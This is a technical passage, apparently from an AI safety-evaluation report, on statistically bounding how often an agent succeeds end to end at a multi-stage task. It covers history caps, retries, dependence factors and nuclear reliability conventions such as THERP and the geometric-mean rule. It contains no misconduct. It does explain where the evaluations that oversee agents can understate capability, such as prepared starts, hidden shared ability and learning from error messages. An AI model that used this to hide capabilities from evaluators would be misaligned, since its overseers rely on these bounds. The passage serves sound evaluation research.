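Paired runs cannot give an upper bound on end-to-end success below the pair's true joint success probability, except by chance. Suppose four independent stages each succeed with probability 0.1. On average, 1,000 paired runs would produce about ten joint successes, which give an upper confidence bound of 0.017. By comparison, 1,000 full runs would have about a 90% chance of producing no end-to-end success, which would give a bound of 0.003.

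Evaluators who already let the agent continue from stage 1 into stage 2 may as well let it continue to the end, because full runs would take little more time. Evaluators can stop any run as soon as the agent fails, and only one run in ten gets past the first stage. If all stages take equally long, a paired run therefore takes the time of 1.1 stages on average, and a full run takes at most 1.3.

Paired runs are more useful when a task begins with long stages and ends with two short ones, because evaluators can run the final pair many times from a prepared starting state. This could give a tighter upper bound on end-to-end success than testing either stage alone, since an agent that often passes each stage might rarely pass both. Once the agent has passed the first stage of the pair a few times, multilevel splitting can reduce the work further by restarting the agent from the states it reached.

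Choosing the best pair after seeing the results requires the same correction as choosing the best stage. Four stages form six pairs, so each pair needs an error rate of α/6. If evaluators run each pair 300 times and no run succeeds at both stages, the corrected upper limit for any chosen pair is 0.016 instead of 0.01. Pooling all 1,800 runs gives a limit of 0.0017 on the smallest joint probability, and therefore on end-to-end success.

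Existing records of stage trials often lack the joint measurements that these calculations need. The forty failures on "Implement paper" that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed include none, so the upper bound remains 0.088.

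## Limits on how much earlier success helps later stages

A developer without joint measurements may still have reason to think that passing one stage does little to help an agent pass the next. For example, renting a server doesn't make an agent better at guessing a password. If the developer can use such reasons to limit the probability that the agent passes each stage after passing the earlier ones, the upper bound on end-to-end success is lower.

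### History caps

A history cap cᵢ limits the success probability of stage i whatever happened in the earlier stages:

P(stage i succeeds | h) ≤ cᵢ for every history h

The history h covers everything so far that could affect the next result. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues include in h the agent's memory, its random choices and the state of the software around it.

If every stage has a history cap, the probability of end-to-end success is at most the product of the caps:

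1. Runs can pass stages 1 to i − 1 through many different histories. The conditional rate of stage i is the average of P(stage i succeeds | h) over those histories, weighted by how often each occurs.
2. Every value in this average is at most cᵢ, so the conditional rate is also at most cᵢ.
3. By the chain rule, the probability of end-to-end success is the product of the conditional rates, so it is at most c₁ × … × cₖ.

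The proof doesn't assume that the stages are independent. Suppose an agent passes stage 1 with probability 0.1, then passes stage 2 with probability 0.1 if it passed stage 1 and 0.01 if it failed. The stages are positively dependent, but caps of 0.1 still limit the probability of passing both to 0.01. The average success rate at stage 2 is only 0.019, so multiplying the two average rates would give 0.0019, about a fifth of the true value. The caps give a valid limit because they restrict the highest success probability at each stage rather than the average.

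If each of four stages has at most a 0.1 probability of success given that all earlier stages succeeded, the probability of end-to-end success is at most 0.0001. The product rule gives the same figure, but here it is an upper bound that holds for any dependence between the stages consistent with those limits.

### Why a cap on averages is not enough

The hidden-variable example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues shows why the cap must hold after every history. If one run in ten has the favorable property, no stage's average success rate can exceed 0.1. But a run that has passed stage 1 must have the property, so it is certain to pass the other stages.

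The only valid history cap for stages 2 to 4 is therefore 1. If the first cap is 0.1, the product of the four caps is 0.1, which equals the weakest-link bound.

The caps also depend on what the history records. In the earlier shared-ability example, the agent works carefully in 10% of runs, and in those runs it passes each stage with probability 0.9. If the history records only which stages the agent has passed, caps of 0.1, 0.82, 0.9 and 0.9 are valid for a single run, and their product is about 0.066. If the history also records whether the agent is working carefully, all four caps must be at least 0.9, and the bound rises to 0.66. The higher bound is the right one if an attacker can choose a prompt that makes the agent careful.

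### Repeated tries under history caps

For a single run, limiting each stage's conditional success rate would be enough. If the agent can retry, the limits must hold after every history, because the history then includes its failed attempts.

Suppose each of four stages has a cap of 0.1, and the agent gets ten tries, each at one stage. If every failure sends it back to the first stage, it needs four successes in a row to finish. That run can end on any try from the fourth to the tenth, so there are seven possible runs. Each has probability at most 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so by Boole's inequality the agent finishes with probability at most 0.0007.

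If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the four successes can fall on any four of the ten tries. There are 210 ways to choose them, so the limit is 0.021, thirty times higher. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also prove that no agent within the caps can do better than one whose tries are independent and succeed with probabilities equal to the caps. When progress is kept, that agent finishes within ten tries with probability 0.013, so the limit from counting is a somewhat high estimate of the risk.

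These limits assume that the agent cannot skip a stage, take another route, or learn enough from its failures to exceed a cap. An agent that passes a stage 10% of the time on its first try and 30% after reading its own error messages has a cap of at least 0.3 at that stage.

### Why stage trials do not test the caps

Trials from a prepared start measure how the agent performs after one artificial history, and running more of them gives no information about other histories. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that their method does not test the assumption that prepared-start rates are valid caps. Their bound of 1 in 16,600, from forty failed stage trials, depends on this assumption, which can fail if the prepared start differs from the states the agent reaches by itself, if several attempts share a hidden cause, or if the agent improves between attempts.

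Full runs can test part of the assumption. If 29 runs pass stage 1 and all of them then fail stage 2, the conditional rate at stage 2 is at most 0.1 at 95% confidence. An agent that passes stage 1 one time in ten would need about 290 full runs to produce those 29. Testing stage 4 the same way requires 29 runs that have passed the first three stages. If each conditional rate is 0.1, that takes about 29,000 full runs, nearly as many as the roughly 30,000 needed to rule out an end-to-end success rate of 1 in 10,000 directly.

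Multilevel splitting would reduce the work, but it still measures an average over the histories that occurred. That average is enough for a single run but not for an agent that can retry.

Sometimes the way a stage works limits the chance of passing it. If an agent has to guess a random six-digit code and the system locks after three wrong guesses, the agent's chance of success is at most 3 in a million, however well the earlier stages went. A developer would still have to show that the agent can't find the code in a file or reset the lock.

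Evaluators might also add notes, hints and working tools to the prepared start, to try to make it better than any the agent could reach by itself. A failure from such a start would be stronger evidence for a cap. However, Shao and colleagues found that a hint can hinder a model, so evaluators would have to try several starts and use the highest success rate they find.

### Allowing earlier success to help by a limited factor

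A developer who can't justify caps equal to the measured stage rates may be able to defend a weaker assumption. Let pᵢ be the average success rate of stage i, and suppose that passing all the earlier stages multiplies it by at most λ. The conditional rate is then at most λpᵢ, and it can't exceed 1. By the chain rule,

P(all k stages succeed) ≤ p₁ × min(1, λp₂) × … × min(1, λpₖ)

For four stages at 0.1 and λ = 3, the bound is 0.1 × 0.3³ = 0.0027.

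| Largest factor λ by which earlier success helps | Upper bound for four stages at 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.0027 |
| 5 | 0.0125 |
| 9 | 0.073 |
| 10 or more | 0.1 |

The bound grows quickly with λ because it is multiplied by λ once for every stage after the first. To claim a limit of 0.001, the developer would have to show that λ is no more than about 2.15. In the invented table of full runs, the conditional rates after the first stage were four or five times the prepared-start rates. For that table, a λ of 5 gives a bound of 0.0125, close to the actual end-to-end success rate of 0.01.

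A value of λ measured at the second stage may not hold at later stages. In the earlier example of four pairwise independent stages, a paired test of stages 1 and 2 would suggest λ = 1. But an agent that passes both always passes stages 3 and 4, so the bound requires λ = 10.

The developer can use a different factor for each stage. Suppose stage 3 becomes easy once the agent has found a password during stage 2, and nothing else connects the stages. With λ = 10 at stage 3 and λ = 1 elsewhere, the bound is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The developer then needs evidence that there are no other connections, which may be easier to find than a precise measure of how much the password helps.

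When stages have different success rates, this bound can be higher than the weakest-link bound. For example, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.01 and λ = 10, this bound is 0.05, while the weakest-link bound is 0.01. Both bounds are valid, so the developer can use the smaller one.

λ can be larger for very hard stages. Earlier success can at most double a success rate of 0.5, but it could multiply a rate of 0.001 by up to a thousand. A λ measured on moderately hard stages may therefore be much too small for the hardest ones.

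### Bounds and conventions in reliability engineering

Engineers who assess nuclear plants use other rules to estimate how often all of a plant's backup components fail together. As in Bishop and Povyakalo's work, joint component failure corresponds to an agent's end-to-end success, so underestimating either is the dangerous error.

The next table applies several rules to four stages, each at 0.1. Some rules give an upper bound if a stated assumption holds. Others are conventions that produce a usable figure, but the true probability could be higher.

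| Rule | Result | Bound or convention |
|---|---|---|
| History caps of 0.1 | 0.0001 | Bound, if the caps hold |
| Operator-error formula, low dependence | 0.0003 | Convention |
| Operator-error formula, moderate dependence | 0.0012 | Convention |
| Earlier success helps by at most a factor of 3 | 0.0027 | Bound, if the factor is right |
| Geometric mean of the product and the smallest rate | 0.0032 | Convention |
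| One tenth of successes have a common cause | 0.010 | Convention |
| 90% belief that dependence is no worse than independence | 0.010 | Bound on the average, given that belief |
| Operator-error formula, high dependence | 0.017 | Convention |
| Weakest link | 0.1 | Bound under any dependence |

#### The geometric mean

The geometric-mean rule comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which assessed accident risks at commercial nuclear plants. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, explain the rule with two valves that an operator might wrongly leave closed after maintenance. For the probability of making both errors, the NRC study used the product of the individual probabilities as the lower limit and the smaller of the two as the upper limit. In cases of "loose coupling",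 it took the geometric mean of these limits, which is the square root of their product.

For four stages at 0.1, the limits are 0.0001 and 0.1, so the rule gives

√(0.0001 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0032

The true probability could be about thirty times higher. The lower limit also holds only if there is no negative dependence between stages. If negative dependence is possible, the lower bound here is zero, which would make the geometric mean zero as well.

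The study justified the rule by assuming that the unknown probability has a lognormal distribution between the limits, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The middle of that curve corresponds to the geometric mean. According to Samanta and Mitra, the Lewis report, a later review of the study, called this choice arbitrary and objected that the lower limit is often absurdly low. A very low limit also lowers the estimate. For ten stages at 0.1 each, the rule gives about 1 in 316,000, although the upper bound is still 0.1.

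The Lewis report also defends such models, arguing that most of them will not give wildly different answers and that using one is justified "provided the uncertainty is estimated and indicated". Samanta and Mitra followed this advice by fitting several distributions between the same limits and treating the spread of their central values as part of the uncertainty.

For the four-stage task, however, a normal distribution puts the central value at 0.05, halfway between the limits and sixteen times the lognormal value. Reporting the range of central values would be honest, but its upper end still isn't an upper bound.

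#### A common cause for a fixed share of failures

Another rule in Samanta and Mitra's survey, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that makes all the components fail together. Fleming and Raabe estimated β for six types of component and found values mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. If a tenth of an agent's successes at each stage came from a cause that made it pass every stage, the probability of end-to-end success would be about 0.01. If a fifth did, the probability would be about 0.02.

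Fleming and Raabe thought the similar values suggested that β might be more fundamental than the rate of common-cause failures. Edwards and Watson replied that nobody had shown dependent and independent failures to be alike enough to justify taking a ratio. Samanta and Mitra add that the model doesn't distinguish between an operator repeating a mistake on one component after another and a single fault that affects several components. These estimates describe equipment and give a developer no reason to expect the same values for an agent.

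#### Dependence levels for operator errors

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), described by Swain and Guttmann (1980) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimates how often people make mistakes in a sequence of tasks. An analyst judges which of five levels best describes how strongly one error makes the next more likely. If p is the probability of the second error in isolation, its conditional probability after the first is as follows:

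| Dependence level | Conditional probability | With p = 0.1 | Four in a row at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0003 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0012 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.55 | 0.017 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Each formula mixes complete dependence with independence. Under low dependence, for example, the second error is certain with probability 1/20 and otherwise occurs with its usual probability p. Nobody documented a technical basis for the weights 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2, which analysts have used unchanged for decades.

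Under the mixture, the conditional probability is at least 0.05 even at the low dependence level. At that level, four errors with probability 0.001 each have a joint probability of about 1 in 7.6 million, compared with 1 in a trillion under independence. Low dependence is equivalent to λ = 1.45 at p = 0.1 and to λ = 51 at p = 0.001.

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, object that THERP's formulas can conflict with probability theory. In their example, event A has probability 0.7 and event B has probability 0.04. A and B can't happen together more often than B happens, so the conditional probability of B given A is at most 0.04/0.7, or about 0.057. They give THERP's range as 0.028 to 0.7, but they printed the formulas with an extra factor P(A), which turns conditional probabilities into joint ones. Without that factor, the range is 0.04 to 1. Their objection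 still holds, because even THERP's low-dependence level gives 0.088, which is above the 0.057 limit.

They also show that applying the same dependence level in both directions gives inconsistent results unless the two events are equally likely. For stages with success rates of 0.1 and 0.5, low dependence gives a joint probability of 0.0525 if the calculation starts with the harder stage and 0.0725 if it starts with the easier one. An analyst could avoid this contradiction by always calculating in task order, but the impossible values would remain. The formulas also have no level for negative dependence, such as when an operator who notices one mistake is more careful with the next step.

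Herberger and Boring concede that THERP has provided useful insights for decades, but they expect the conflict to become more serious in computer simulations and work with large amounts of data. Their replacement rule starts from the highest conditional probability that the two events' separate rates allow. High dependence is halfway between that value and independence, intermediate dependence halfway between high and independence, and low dependence halfway between intermediate and independence. For four stages that each have a 0.1 success rate, these levels give end-to-end success rates of 0.017, 0.0034 and 0.0010. The new rule avoids impossible values for a pair of events, but its halfway points are as much a convention as the old weights.

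Both methods rely on an analyst's judgment of the level of dependence, and the choice between low and high changes the THERP result for four stages by a factor of more than fifty. THERP also describes how one operator error leads to another, but an inability argument requires data on how one success leads to another, which THERP does not provide.

#### All or nothing in earthquake assessments

Earthquake assessments often use an even simpler convention. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026), in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, cite industry guidance that treats identical backup equipment as fully dependent and all other equipment as independent. An evaluator who used this rule for the four-stage task would have to choose between 0.1 (full dependence) and 0.0001 (independence).

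Korlapati and colleagues instead divide the variation in each component's strength into a part shared with other components and a part of its own. Failures are independent once the shared part is known, as in the shared-ability model of an agent. In one example, a system has two identical tanks and fails only if both do. For an earthquake that gives each tank a 50% chance of failing, the example's figures imply a probability of about 0.31 that both fail. That probability would be 0.25 if the failures were independent and 0.5 if they were fully dependent. The method can represent partial dependence, but Korlapati and colleagues assume the size of the shared part in this example.

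They also warn that relying on the weakest component can make a system look safer than it is when any single failure would disable it. If two components each fail with probability 0.1, the weakest-component estimate of the system's failure probability is 0.1, but the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 0.2.

### Belief that dependence is not worse than independence

*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) starts from a real licensing case. A protection system had two software channels and would fail only if both failed on the same demand. To claim a failure probability of at most 1 in a million, the engineers multiplied their estimates for the two channels, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. They argued that both estimates were pessimistic enough to make up for any modest dependence between the channels.

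Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this uses pessimism about the channels to offset optimism about their dependence without measuring either. They ask instead how confident the assessor is that dependence is "not worse than independence", meaning that the joint failure probability is no higher than the product of the channels' failure probabilities. Some engineers had been willing to say they were 90% confident of independence. Littlewood and Povyakalo consider such a claim unrealistic because exact independence is a single point on a continuous scale. A belief that dependence lies on one side of that point is easier to defend.

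Their simplest result takes the separate failure rates as known. For an agent, it applies to stage success rates in the same way. Let d be the assessor's doubt, the probability that dependence is worse than independence. If it isn't worse, end-to-end success is at most the product. If it is, the weakest-link bound still applies. The assessor's overall probability of end-to-end success is therefore at most

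(1 − d) × product + d × smallest stage rate

With four stages at 0.1 and 90% confidence, this is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01

The 10% doubt accounts for more than 99% of the result. Adding more stages at 0.1 would make the product smaller but leave the answer at 0.01. To claim a probability of at most 0.001 for the four stages, the assessor would have to be 99.1% confident.

One very hard stage lowers the upper bound much more. Stages with success rates of 0.001, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 also have a product of 0.0001, but their weakest-link bound is 0.001. With the same 10% doubt, the result is about 0.0002. Littlewood and Povyakalo find the same effect when one channel is much more reliable than the other, but point out that engineers use two channels to avoid needing one that is nearly reliable enough by itself.

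#### Adding failed full runs

The bound is lower when the whole system has also run without failure in tests. Littlewood and Povyakalo give an example with two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, and an initial doubt of 10%. Before any test of the whole system, the assessor's probability of joint failure is at most about 1 in 10,000. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, it is at most about 1 in 48,000.

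Under their method, 100 failed full runs of the four-stage task lower the limit from 0.01 to about 0.0005. An end-to-end success rate of 0.1 would almost certainly have produced at least one success in 100 runs, so the assessor can practically rule it out. The most damaging possibility that remains is a rate of about 0.01, which has a fair chance of producing no successes. With these failures, an assessor who wants to claim at most 0.001 needs only 79% confidence that dependence is not worse than independence.

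The 100 failures alone give a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.03, whereas 0.0005 is the highest average success rate that the assessor's beliefs allow after the test. Littlewood and Povyakalo warn that their calculation is conservative only for this average. The belief that produces the highest average gives no weight to success rates much above 0.01, which many assessors would consider too optimistic.

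#### Where the confidence comes from

Littlewood and Povyakalo think the main difficulty with their method is putting a number on the assessor's doubt, because that number may be little more than a guess. They think the method is most useful for challenging other people's claims. A regulator can calculate how much doubt a claim allows and ask whether the evidence justifies so little doubt. For a new system, they suggest calculating how much doubt earlier successful systems of the same kind could have tolerated, and using the smallest value. AI developers don't yet have a comparable record of agents whose safety cases turned out to be right.

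The only data Littlewood and Povyakalo found come from an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared separately written versions of the same program. In 139 of 162 pairs, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that dependence was no worse than independence, which suggests a doubt of about 14% in that hypothesis. Littlewood and Povyakalo caution that the programs were not comparable to real safety systems. The 14% may also be too low, since a test can fail to detect dependence when there are few failures to compare.

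In experiments, separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for every program. An ability that several stages rely on could likewise make an agent tend to succeed at those stages together, so a developer would need specific evidence to claim even 90% confidence in a limit on how much earlier success helps later stages.

Doubt affects the other bounds in the same way. If a developer is 90% sure that history caps of 0.1 hold, the probability of end-to-end success is again at most about 0.01. If the developer is 90% sure that earlier success helps by at most a factor of 3, the bound is 0.9 × 0.0027 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.012. Showing that the factor is 1 instead of 3 would lower this bound only to 0.010, while halving the doubt to 5% would lower it to 0.0076.
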